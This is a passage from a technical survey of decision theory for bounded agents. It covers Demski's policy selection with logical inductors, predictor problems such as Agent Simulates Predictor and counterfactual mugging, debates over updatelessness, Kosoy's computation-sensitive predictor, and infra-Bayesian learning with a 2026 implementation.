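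This works on Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) and several related problems. But the agent has to follow a policy chosen by a reasoner much weaker than itself, and someone has to decide how weak that reasoner should be.

### The selection rule

In problem *n*, the agent can run the inductor to stage *n*. It picks its policy at a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), which could be the logarithm of *n*. Write *m* for *f*(*n*), Pₙ for the inductor's prices at stage *n*, and Π for the set of policies the agent considers. Each policy is a program that takes Pₙ as its input and outputs an act. The agent then follows three rules:

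Best policy: the *p* in Π with the highest value of Eₘ( U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p* )

Chosen policy: a random member of Π if the agent is exploring, and otherwise the best policy

Act: whatever the chosen policy outputs when its input is Pₙ

Eₘ is the expected payoff according to the prices at stage *m*, and U(*x*) is the payoff in problem *x*. The formula uses *x* instead of *n* because the market at stage *m* may not yet trade sentences that contain a number as long as *n*. The agent therefore looks for the policy that does best in a problem *x* when it knows only that *f*(*x*) = *m*. If *f* is log₂ *n*, rounded down, then *m* is 19 for problem 1,000,000, as it is for every problem from 524,288 to 1,048,575. This vagueness should do little harm, because the policy runs later and can look up sentences about the real *n*.

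The rule is evidential, since it weights each payoff by its probability given the policy. Evidential reasoning failed in ASP because the agent already knew what was in the box. At stage *m* the agent doesn't know the contents yet, so its choice of policy can still be evidence about them.

The set Π has to grow with *n* so that it eventually includes the best policy, but it mustn't grow too fast. Suppose it contains 1,000 untested policies, each worth $1,000, and the market's estimates are off by up to $500 either way. The policy with the highest estimate will probably look worth nearly $1,500, and the agent will pick it because of an error. Demski argued that if the market regularly overestimates the chosen policy by some amount, a trader can make money by finding all the policies whose estimates are close to the highest and betting that they will do worse than estimated. This works only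 if the set grows slowly enough for the trader to search it in time. Demski thought it quite likely that some rate of growth would work, but he didn't work one out.

### Exploring where the predictor can see it

In logical inductor decision theory, the agent learned to two-box from its random trials because the predictor couldn't foresee them. *Predictable Exploration*, the post that led to policy selection, describes this as a general problem, since a surprise trial shows only what happens when the agent acts unexpectedly. In Newcomb's problem, the agent needs to learn what happens when everyone can foresee that it will one-box.

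The agent can't use trials that its inductor can predict in advance, because it would then know that it was going to one-box in this problem, and its estimate of what two-boxing would earn could be nonsense. The trials must be unpredictable to the inductor when the agent evaluates policies, but predictable to the predictor. Choosing the policy early makes this possible, because the agent can base its trials on sentences that the inductor can't predict at stage *f*(*n*) but that a predictor that runs for longer can work out.

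If an agent that usually two-boxes decides at stage *f*(*n*) to try one-boxing, the predictor predicts this and fills the box, so the trial earns $1,000,000 instead of nothing. The agent learns that a policy of one-boxing earns more, and starts to choose it when it isn't exploring.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploring single acts in this way would go badly because an opponent who foresees cooperation can defect, which is one reason to explore policies instead. *Predictable Exploration* describes a policy called NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent cooperates and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q* and NicerBot with probability *q* + 0.01. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, the opponent averages 1.02 + *q*, so it does best by cooperating 99% of the time, which gets it 2.01. NicerBot then gets 1.98,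 slightly less than the 2 it would get if both always cooperated.

However, an opponent that bases its decision on its final beliefs would defect against NicerBot, and a shrewder one might defect to teach the agent to adopt a more generous policy.

### The order of the three stages

For policy selection to succeed in ASP, the agent has to choose its policy first, the predictor has to get far enough to work out that choice, and the agent can then think for as long as it likes. Writing *g*(*n*) for the predictor's stage, as before, the order is

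*f*(*n*) < *g*(*n*) < *n*,

and the first gap has to be wide enough for the predictor to repeat the agent's selection.

Take problem 1,000,000. Let the agent choose its policy at stage log₂ *n*, which is 19, and let the predictor stop at stage √*n*, which is 1,000. Suppose that the inductor has sensible beliefs from stage 15 onwards, and that a predictor at stage 1,000 has time to repeat what the agent did at stage 19. (The 15 is invented, since the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about any particular stage.)

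1. At stage 19, the agent considers the policy of one-boxing whatever it finds out. It expects the predictor to see that policy and fill the box, so the policy is worth about $1,000,000.
2. It also considers the policy of acting on its final beliefs. It expects the predictor to see that this leads to two-boxing, so the policy is worth about $1,000. The agent chooses to one-box.
3. At stage 1,000, the predictor has worked out which policy the agent chose. Its price for one-boxing is close to $1, and it fills the box.
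4. At stage 1,000,000, the agent knows that the box is full and that taking both boxes would earn $1,001,000. Its policy ignores this, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

If the first two numbers are swapped, the predictor stops at stage 19 and the agent chooses its policy at stage 1,000. By then the agent can compute the predictor's price, so it picks a policy of two-boxing whatever the price is. In the long run it gets $1,000, like an agent that decides by its final beliefs. Because it chooses so late, it gains nothing by choosing a policy instead of an act.

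| Agent chooses policy at stage | Predictor stops at stage | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1,000 | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| 19 | 19 | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 19 | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| 4 | 19 | Anybody's guess | Anybody's guess |

In the second row, the agent can already look up the price when it chooses, as in Garrabrant's example of an agent and a predictor at the same stage. An agent that used log₂ log₂ *n* would choose at stage 4, well before this predictor stops, but under our assumption its beliefs would then be close to arbitrary.

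For any *f*, the agent will two-box against predictors that stop before *f*(*n*), and in the long run it will one-box against those that stop well after. So *f* determines which predictors the agent treats as too weak to care about. Demski had said that there must be such predictors, and this agent has a definite boundary for them, but the boundary depends on its designer's arbitrary choice of *f*.

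A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* explained why agents that search for proofs can't easily do the same thing. In the commenter's example, the predictor searches for proofs for a time T₁, using Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that it is consistent, and the agent reasons in plain Peano Arithmetic for a much longer time T₂. If the agent stopped at some T₀ well before T₁, it could prove that one-boxing has a short proof which the predictor will find, and it would get the million. But an agent that always stopped at T₀ would do badly in problems that reward more thought. To decide whether to stop, the agent needs a moment early enough that it can prove the predictor could still follow its choice, but late enough that it has already checked that the predictor's limited search will reach no false conclusions. The commenter thought such a moment very unlikely to exist, because of the bounded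 version of Löb's theorem. A logical inductor probably does have one, since it can learn to trust a stronger system's short proofs without checking them all.

### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

An agent can also learn too much about things other than predictors. *Counterfactual mugging* involves Omega, the usual name in this literature for a powerful, truthful predictor. In the version with a *logical coin*, Omega picks a digit of π without regard to whether it is odd or even. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is even, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid had the digit been odd, and if so, gives the agent $1,000.

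When Omega asks for the money, an agent that can compute the digit knows that it is odd. Paying now just loses $100. Before the agent knew the digit, however, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. The agent doesn't need to be completely ignorant for this to hold. Paying has the higher expected value as long as the probability of an even digit is above 1 in 11.

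Demski's agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard for the inductor to compute by stage *f*(*n*). If the digit is easier than that, a slower-growing *f* will make the agent pay, but the agent then takes longer to become sensible. To put rough numbers on this, suppose that the inductor learns the *k*th digit of π at stage *k*, and keep the assumption that its beliefs are sensible from stage 15. In problem 1,000,000, the agent behaves as follows:

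| *f*(*n*) | Stage | Pays if the coin is the 500th digit | Pays if the coin is the 10th digit | First problem with sensible beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*n* | 1,000 | No | No | 225 |
| log₂ *n* | 19 | Yes | No | 32,768 |
| log₂ log₂ *n* | 4 | Anybody's guess | Anybody's guess | 2^32,768 |

The last number has 9,865 digits. An agent that used log₂ log₂ *n* would be ignorant enough to pay for the 10th digit, but it would also be ignorant of nearly everything else for longer than anyone could wait.

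Demski considers this a real trade-off. To pay on coins that are easier to compute, an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously. An inductor that hasn't yet worked out the 10th digit of π probably gives weight to many other false arithmetic claims, and a policy chosen at that stage may sacrifice real money for the sake of worlds that make no sense.

### Choosing f

Choosing *f* raises the problem of weak predictors within the agent itself. Kosoy asked why an agent should care about a predictor that has hardly computed anything. The same question applies to the early beliefs of Demski's agent, which it follows even after it has better ones. The limiting case is similar too. If *f* stopped growing at stage 4, the agent would keep choosing its policy from the same poor beliefs, and its choice would depend on the problem little more than `return DEFECT` does.

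In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". It relies on choosing *f* so that the agent settles on a policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns whatever it ought to ignore. He offers no principle for finding that point, only results about what happens as *n* grows, and these take hold at larger *n* when *f* grows slowly. He says it would be surprising if there were a principled choice of *f*, but also surprising if there were nothing formal to say about it.

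He gives a reason to doubt that any one stage is the right one. Someone looking at a decision problem from outside can put different agents into it and see how each does. An agent inside the problem can't, because it is already one particular agent and the box is already full or empty. Going back to an early stage recovers something like the outside view. But each early stage gives a slightly different version of the problem, depending on how much the agent had worked out by then, and none is marked as correct.

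Another difficulty is that *f* sorts facts by how hard they are to compute, while an agent needs to sort them by whether anyone is responding to how it would use them. Suppose a quick calculation gives a hint about Omega's digit that is right 95% of the time, and Omega leaves the hint unchanged when working out what the agent would have done if the digit had been odd. Paying is then worth $945 if the hint is "even" but −$45 if it is "odd", so the agent should refuse when the hint is "odd". An agent that uses the hint this way averages $472.50, compared with $450 for one that always pays. The agent therefore does better to choose its policy after learning the hint but before learning the digit. If Omega changed the hint along with the digit, the agent would do better to choose before seeing either.

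An agent may have some knowledge from the start, in which case choosing its policy at an earlier stage won't remove it. In a problem that Demski calls Planting Flowers, a creator reads an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists, it plants the flowers, for much the same reason that it one-boxes in ASP. But if its designer has included "this agent exists" among its axioms, it knows that it exists at every stage.

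Policy selection also appears to fail on Troll Bridge. Crossing the bridge earns 10 and staying put earns 5, but a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent is exploring, which leaves the agent with nothing. Demski sketches a proof, using Löb's theorem, that the agent will come to expect an explosion whenever it crosses and so stop crossing except to explore, and a slower *f* only postpones this. He hadn't checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it.

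### Letting an even earlier stage decide

Perhaps the agent could choose *f* itself. In the comments on Demski's post, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for ASP and counterfactual muggings at the beginning and decide at once how to handle any it found. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them.

Richard Ngo later suggested applying *f* twice. The agent would run the inductor to stage *f*(*f*(*n*)) and use those beliefs to decide how stage *f*(*n*) should choose the policy. For problem 1,000,000 with *f*(*n*) = log₂ *n*, the beliefs at stage 4 would determine how stage 19 chooses the policy for stage 1,000,000. Ideally, stage 4 would leave almost every decision to stage 19 and settle only the few that are better made without stage 19's additional information.

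Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to ignore, because an agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings that nobody thinks exist, and one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate. Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Demski, said that they had tried adding levels, which helps in particular cases. But a very early stage still has control, and it can make silly decisions, including about when to hand over. Soto argued that no general solution is possible. He equated having overly chaotic beliefs with having learned too little, and knowing what one should have ignored with having learned too much. An agent can't tell which facts to ignore unless it has already thought about them or was lucky in the beliefs it started with.

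This seems right as an argument against a rule that works for every inductor and every problem. It doesn't rule out an *f* that works well in the problems an agent is likely to meet, and Soto accepts that some choices may be better than others in practice.

Choosing *f* is even harder when there are other agents, because a player's best *f* depends on its opponent's. Demski expected the outcome of a game to change a great deal if the players had different *f*s. In the game of dividing $10, a player who settles its number at stage 4 can get $9 against one who waits until stage 19, so each has a reason to choose earlier than the other. This pushes both towards stages at which their beliefs are worst. If both choose at stage 4, neither can see what the other is doing, and both get nothing if both choose 9. Demski later described updateless agents in general as competing in this way to decide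 first, with less time to think and a more complicated choice to make.

### Later arguments about what to ignore

The disagreement over *f* continued in different terms. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), whose title answers Demski's, argues that learning a fact generally conflicts with keeping the strategic benefits of not having learned it. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn whatever it likes and then react as its earlier self would have wanted.

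Policy selection fits Yudkowsky's description, since the agent runs its inductor all the way to stage *n* and the only thing it chooses early is how to use the result. But the earlier self still has to decide how it wants the agent to react, and Soto replied that this was the question he had meant all along. Letting an act depend on a fact helps in some situations and invites exploitation in others, and no rule can tell these situations apart without relying on the agent's starting beliefs. Agents with different starting beliefs may therefore choose policies that conflict.

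One commenter proposed that the agent ignore observations when that helps, but always act on the results of its own calculations. This amounts to setting *f*(*n*) equal to *n*. The agent would pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss but not after a logical one, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose some money, and couldn't see why logical muggings would be common.

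In ASP, however, such an agent would compute the prediction, act on it and get $1,000. The commenter suggested that an agent in a world full of such problems could find some other way to commit itself. Soto answered that it would have to choose the commitment before it had thought about much, so it might choose badly. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between calculating and observing. The proposal avoids choosing an *f*, but only by treating every predictor slower than the agent as too weak to matter, however much money that costs the agent.

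### When a commitment should run out

In Demski's basic method, the agent cannot change its policy once it has chosen one. The policy may be sophisticated enough to have the agent consider what other policies would do and copy a better one, but nothing guarantees this. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier choice.

One option is to let commitments expire. In the 2019 exchange, Demski hoped for a version without an arbitrary cutoff, and Kosoy suggested that the agent might be able to choose any finite cutoff as it goes along. Demski listed some ways of doing this:

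- The agent names a time at which the commitment will end.
- The agent names a time at which it will name the time.
- The agent names an *ordinal*, and then a smaller ordinal at every step, until there is none left to name and the commitment ends.

Ordinals extend the counting numbers. After all the finite ones comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. If the agent starts at 5, it can keep the commitment going for five more steps. If it starts at ω, it has to name a finite number next, but that number can be as large as it likes. If it starts at ω + 10, it can spend ten steps counting down to ω and use them to find out how long the commitment should last. Every such commitment ends eventually, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

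The length of the commitment can matter a lot. Against a predictor that fills the box after 100 rounds of one-boxing, an agent that commits to one-boxing for 99 rounds and then goes back to two-boxing gives up $99,000 and never finds a full box. If it had committed for one more round, it would have found the million in round 101. If ten steps are enough to learn how the predictor works, an agent that doesn't yet know would do better to start at ω + 10 than to guess a number at once.

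A commitment could also end because of what the agent learns, instead of after a set time. *Open-minded updatelessness* starts from the observation that an agent with limited resources may not have thought of every possibility when it made its commitment. When the agent thinks of a new possibility, it revises its original prior to include it and checks whether the commitment still looks good by the revised prior. Suppose an agent has committed to paying Omega. Learning that the digit is odd wouldn't release the agent, because it had already considered that possibility. Realizing that Omega might be lying could release it, if that had never occurred to it before. This is more flexible than a fixed expiry date, but Soto's objection still applies, because the agent judges the commitment by a prior, and somebody has to specify which prior to use and which discoveries count as new.

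Demski wanted a test for these schemes that didn't rely on intuition. He suspected the right one was whether a scheme helps an agent achieve a good regret bound, the kind of standard Kosoy uses, without writing commitments into the definition of regret. He would have accepted grades of rationality, one for each ordinal, as long as a larger ordinal was always better. But an agent can go wrong by making *f* too slow as well as too fast, so he wanted a standard of rationality that would settle the choice. He thought the case for ignoring one's observations was strong when the agent's prior is meaningful and includes the truth. An early-stage inductor's prices are a poor substitute for such a prior, but he didn't think this was a reason to give up on updateless reasoning altogether.

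## A predictor that succeeds only when the agent avoids expensive computation

An agent that uses policy selection has to follow a choice it made before it had thought much. Kosoy replied to Demski's idea of deciding early with a construction that gets a similar result without an early stage. The agent may think as hard as it likes, but it learns from experience that it loses the predictor's cooperation if it thinks too hard in a round with the predictor.

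In the comments on Finnveden's post, she described an agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against the same predictor many times. The predictor already has the agent's source code. Each round goes as follows:

1. The predictor receives the agent's *state*, which is everything the agent has stored by the start of the round, along with any random bits the agent will use.
2. It simulates the agent's round within a fixed budget of computing steps.
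3. If the simulation finishes, the predictor plays whatever move the simulated agent makes. If the budget runs out first, it plays D.

For simplicity, Kosoy assumed that no program the agent starts in one round is still running in the next. She gave D only as an example of what the predictor might do after a failed simulation, but the choice of default matters.

Take Fortnow and Whang's payoffs again, with 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector. Call a round cheap if the predictor can finish simulating it. The agent has four options:

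| What the agent does | Predictor plays | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap round, cooperates | C | 3 |
| Cheap round, defects | D | 1 |
| Expensive round, cooperates | D | 0 |
| Expensive round, defects | D | 1 |

An agent hurts itself by simulating this predictor. Running the predictor's program takes at least as many steps as the predictor has, so the predictor can't finish simulating the agent and plays D. The agent's simulation correctly shows this move. The agent then gets 1 if it defects, or 0 if it diagonalises, since playing the opposite of the predictor's move means cooperating.

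### An agent that chooses what to compute

In most theories of reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't choose what to compute. Its designer fixes a set of hypotheses, and the agent uses computing power on all of them in every round. Kosoy's agent instead has access to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time, and it learns which programs are worth running and when. She calls this *Turing reinforcement learning*, after Alan Turing's model of a general-purpose computer. In 2019 she described the idea as rather half-baked.

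Running a program is therefore an action, like playing C or D, and can have consequences. The agent can learn that long calculations tend to come before the predictor's defections, much as it might learn that pressing a certain button gives it a shock.

### Judging a hypothesis by what it guarantees

The agent can't describe its whole environment, because the environment includes a predictor that simulates the agent. Kosoy therefore lets it use *incomplete hypotheses*, which constrain some features of the environment and leave the rest open. The agent judges each hypothesis by the highest payoff it can guarantee if the hypothesis is true and everything left open goes as badly as possible.

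Kosoy's first example was *XOR blackmail*. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. An owner who always pays loses $10,990 on average, and one who always refuses loses $10,000. Under evidential reasoning, the owner should still pay once the letter has arrived, because paying is then a sure sign that there are no termites.

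Two incomplete hypotheses fit everything an owner could observe over many rounds:

- "Termites come 1% of the time, whatever I do." This guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000, which the owner can achieve by never paying.
- "If I get a letter and pay, there are no termites." This guarantees only that the loss won't exceed $1,000,000, because it leaves open whether a letter will ever come.

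An agent that learns well eventually does at least as well as the best guarantee given by any true hypothesis in its prior. It therefore refuses to pay because of the first hypothesis. The second hypothesis has no effect, even though no observation will ever refute it.

The same comparison applies to the predictor. The hypothesis "if I run nothing expensive and play C, the predictor plays C" guarantees a payoff of 3, even though it doesn't specify what happens in any other kind of round. A more detailed hypothesis might describe exactly how the predictor responds to each possible state of the agent. That hypothesis guarantees only 1, even if the agent can observe its own state, because it doesn't specify which state the agent will be in, and in the worst case the predictor responds to that state with D.

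So the agent learns to use little computation in each round and to cooperate. A rough rule about its own behaviour gains it 2 points a round, and a complete account of how the predictor works does not increase its payoff.

Experimenting moves this agent toward the right choice, although it misled the value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied. Suppose the agent usually cooperates and suspects that the predictor will play C whatever the agent does, in which case defecting would earn 4. It tries defecting in a round where it does little computation, but the predictor has the agent's state and random bits, so it foresees the trial and plays D. The agent gets 1 and drops the idea. Against Bell and colleagues' predictor, which responds only to the probabilities in the agent's policy, the same trial would have appeared to confirm the agent's suspicion.

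### What the construction assumes

The agent's prior must be able to express side effects of computation. In most models, the environment responds only to what an agent does, not to how it reached its decision, so a hypothesis can't depend on whether the agent ran an expensive computation. Kosoy thinks a prior that allows such effects is more realistic anyway. But it also gives the agent many more possible regularities to consider, and she suggested favouring hypotheses with few side effects.

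She also assumes that the agent can't exploit the predictor. Playing D after a failed simulation helps to ensure this. Suppose instead that the predictor plays C with probability *z* when its budget runs out. An agent that runs something expensive and defects then averages

4*z* + (1 − *z*) = 1 + 3*z*,

which is more than 3 if *z* is above two thirds. With the prizes in Newcomb's problem, the agent would do better to overwhelm the predictor only if *z* were above 0.999. Access to the random bits matters for the same reason. If the predictor could see only that the agent cooperates 51% of the time, and always predicted the likelier move, it would play C every time and the agent would average 3.49.

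Finally, the rounds must repeat so that the agent can learn what its calculations lead to. Once it has learned this, it cooperates even in a final round, and however steeply it discounts future rewards, because the reward for cooperating comes in the same round. Against the *k*-round predictor, by contrast, it would take both boxes in the last round.

Demski's one-shot case lacks this repetition. His agent can practise on smaller problems while it deliberates, but this happens during its only encounter with the predictor, so a predictor that simulated the encounter from the beginning would have to repeat all the practice. Kosoy's predictor receives a state that already contains what the agent learned in earlier rounds, so it only has to simulate how the agent uses that learning. Demski's predictor has to generalise about the agent's learning instead of simulating it, as a logical inductor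 might when it sees an early commitment.

The other two assumptions can hold in a single encounter. How long Demski's agent thinks before deciding affects the prediction, and a designer could specify a predictor that nobody can exploit. But the agent would have to know both facts from the start, and Kosoy objected that it has to learn them somehow.

### Lowering the predictor's budget

Suppose the agent has three ways of deciding on a move. It can repeat its last move, which takes the predictor 200 steps to simulate; apply a short list of rules, which takes 5,000; or plan twenty rounds ahead, which takes 1,000,000. (The numbers are invented.) Lowering the predictor's budget then has the following effect:

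| Predictor's budget in steps | Ways of deciding it can follow | Agent's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | All three | 3 |
| 100,000 | Repeating and rules | 3 |
| 1,000 | Repeating | 3 |
| 199 | None | 1 |
| 0 | None | 1 |

The payoff stays at 3 until the budget falls below the fewest steps the agent needs to act. Below that, every simulation fails and the predictor always plays D. With a budget of 199 steps, the predictor still runs simulations, but for this agent its output is the same as that of `return DEFECT`.

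(If playing D is cheaper to simulate than playing C, the cost of playing C sets the boundary. A budget between the two lets the predictor simulate some defections correctly, but it would have played D anyway.)

This gives a definite answer to when a predictor is too weak to matter. Above the boundary, the agent can triple its payoff by staying predictable. Below it, nothing the agent does in a round can get more than 1, so it loses nothing by ignoring the predictor. The boundary depends on an amount of computation that the agent can find by trial, whereas in policy selection it depended on a function that the designer had to choose. If the budget is 100,000 steps, the agent could allow itself 200 steps in the first round and double the allowance each round. It would get 3 in every round up to 51,200 steps, then get 0 once at 102,400.

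The boundary depends on the agent. One that needs 10,000 steps to read its own memory gets nothing from a predictor with 1,000 steps, while a simpler agent gets 3. A general agent doesn't have to give up its abilities to satisfy Kosoy's predictor, whereas the exact-match predictor rewarded only a program that could do nothing but one-box. The agent can act by habit in rounds with the predictor and do its hard thinking elsewhere, as long as acting by habit takes little enough computation.

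A demanding calculation can be worth more to the agent than cooperation. Suppose the calculation would earn the agent an extra *v* points from some other task, and the agent can do it only during the round. Running it and defecting gives 1 + *v*, so the agent should avoid the calculation only if *v* is less than 2. In Newcomb's problem, the calculation would have to be worth more than $999,000 to justify running it. As the predictor's compute budget falls, the agent has to give up more useful calculations to stay predictable, and it may reasonably stop giving them up long before the predictor's output becomes constant.

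### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed incomplete hypotheses into a general theory, *infra-Bayesianism*, which they began to publish in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what the agent will observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest case, a *convex set* of distributions, one that contains every mixture of any two of its members. For a single yes-or-no event, the set is a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The idea of using a range comes from the older field of imprecise probability.

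An agent considering a policy π takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages these over its prior:

value(π) = Σ *w*(*h*) × min { expected payoff of π under μ : μ in *h* }.

Here *h* runs over the hypotheses, *w*(*h*) is the weight of *h*, and μ runs over the distributions in *h*. The agent picks the policy with the highest value. If each hypothesis contains only one distribution, the value is ordinary expected value.

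On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others follow no computable pattern. The set of all distributions that make every second bit zero is an adequate hypothesis. An average over the set can't replace it, because the average is a single distribution that gives definite odds on the other bits. In her view, a Bayesian agent is dogmatically certain that the world is simple enough to compute.

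### Newcomb's problem with contradictions

Applying the worst-case rule directly to Newcomb's problem gives the wrong result. If the prediction could be anything, one-boxing guarantees nothing and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent two-boxes. To avoid this, Kosoy and Appel added an odd assumption to the hypothesis. If the agent ever does something other than what the predictor expected, it receives infinite utility. A good predictor never makes such a mistake, so the agent will never see evidence against the assumption. But it rules out wrong predictions as the worst case:

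| Policy | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Kosoy at first considered this an ad hoc device. She and Appel later replaced it with a hypothesis in which a false prediction is a contradiction, represented by an empty set of distributions over what happens next. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent makes the same choice.

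*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works this out for repeated problems. The hypothesis includes a hidden state that records which policy the predictor expects, and any act that conflicts with that policy leads to a contradiction. An agent that has this hypothesis in its prior and achieves low regret must come to one-box. The same method makes the agent refuse to pay in XOR blackmail.

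It also makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging. Kosoy said in 2019 that incomplete hypotheses didn't work there, because no available hypothesis could describe how Omega responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Recording the expected policy in the hidden state makes such a hypothesis possible.

The method still fails on one version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take just that box *on seeing it full*. Suppose the agent would do so but the predictor wrongly expects otherwise. The predictor leaves the box empty, so the agent never sees it full and the prediction is never tested. No contradiction arises, so the worst case is an empty box whatever the agent's policy. The method works if the prediction is instead about what the agent would do on seeing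 the box *empty*. An agent that would take only the large box on seeing it empty can't see it empty without a contradiction, so it finds the box full and can take both boxes for $1,001,000.

These cases are separated by a condition Kosoy and Appel call *pseudocausality*, which requires that the outcome not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. A slightly worse predictor can therefore be easier to deal with. If it sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent sometimes sees a full box, so a wrong prediction has some chance of being tested. With the infinite-utility device, even a tiny chance stops a wrong prediction from being the worst case.

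All of this assumes that the predictor is always, or almost always, right when its prediction is tested. Kosoy's predictor meets that condition only in rounds where the agent avoids expensive computation, so a hypothesis about it could treat false predictions as contradictions only in those rounds.

### What is known about learning

A good hypothesis in the prior helps only if the agent can learn to rely on it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents what Kosoy has proved about this. A set of hypotheses is *learnable* if some way of choosing policies makes the regret under each hypothesis go to zero as γ approaches 1. Kosoy preferred this limit to Demski's in their dispute over discounting.

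One learnable class consists of *infra-bandits*, hypotheses in which the agent's act in a round fixes a set of possible distributions for what it then observes. To learn them, the agent usually repeats the act with the best average so far and tries the others more and more rarely. If we count the four rows of the first table as four acts, "If I run nothing expensive and play C, it plays C" is an infra-bandit, and the theorem covers the simplest form of Kosoy's claim that her agent will learn to cooperate. The agent only has to keep and compare four averages, so it can use this method without running anything expensive, unless the predictor's budget is tiny.

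Kosoy also proved that the agent can learn hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, provided that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever happens within the limits of the hypothesis. This condition excludes a predictor that never cooperates again after a single defection. Neither the classical theory nor the infra-Bayesian one has a good account of what to do when a single mistake might have permanent consequences.

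*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* nevertheless calls the general guarantees "pretty weak". Low regret restricts what an agent does only in situations that would matter in the worst case under one of its hypotheses. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects everything else to go badly. If it then has more good luck than any of its hypotheses can explain, a policy with low regret may do anything, including touching the stove. To rule this out, the agent would need hypotheses that explain most of its good luck, and it isn't clear how detailed those must be.

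### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents what it calls the first proof-of-concept implementation of such an agent. One of its tests is Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The agent one-boxes with probability *x*. A predictor of accuracy *p* reads this policy and fills the box with probability

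*x* × (2*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*).

Each unit increase in *x* therefore adds 10 × (2*p* − 1) to the average reward through the prediction and subtracts 1 because the agent gives up the transparent box. One-boxing every time is best when *p* is above 0.55, as Lewis's formula also implies. In the simulations, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded where value-based learners fail because it scored whole policies, which was a known remedy. Because the problem was fully specified, the worst-case rule made no difference. The experiment also varied only the predictor's accuracy, not its computing power.

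Other experiments in the paper show what worst-case reasoning gains and costs. In one, the agent chooses between two slot machines, which pay out 30% and 70% of the time. In a risky world, the better machine also has some chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on the world's being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with one:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
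|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret is about a hundred times that of a Bayesian with the right prior.

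An agent facing a predictor that might be constant has to make the same trade-off. If it combines "this predictor rewards cooperation that takes little computation" and "this predictor always plays D" into a single hypothesis, without weighting them, then cooperating guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so it always defects and never learns which is true. If it keeps them as separate hypotheses with weights, it has a reason to try cooperating. A failed trial loses 1 point and a successful one gains 2 points in that round and every later one, so at γ = 0.99 the trial is worthwhile if the first hypothesis has a weight above 1/201.

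The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems without hidden states. It can't handle even the *k*-round predictor, because that has a counter, but it could handle the four-act version of Kosoy's predictor. The paper's regret bounds are also linear, so they allow the agent to keep losing the same amount in every round, whereas an agent that learns in Kosoy's sense must bring its average loss per round towards zero.
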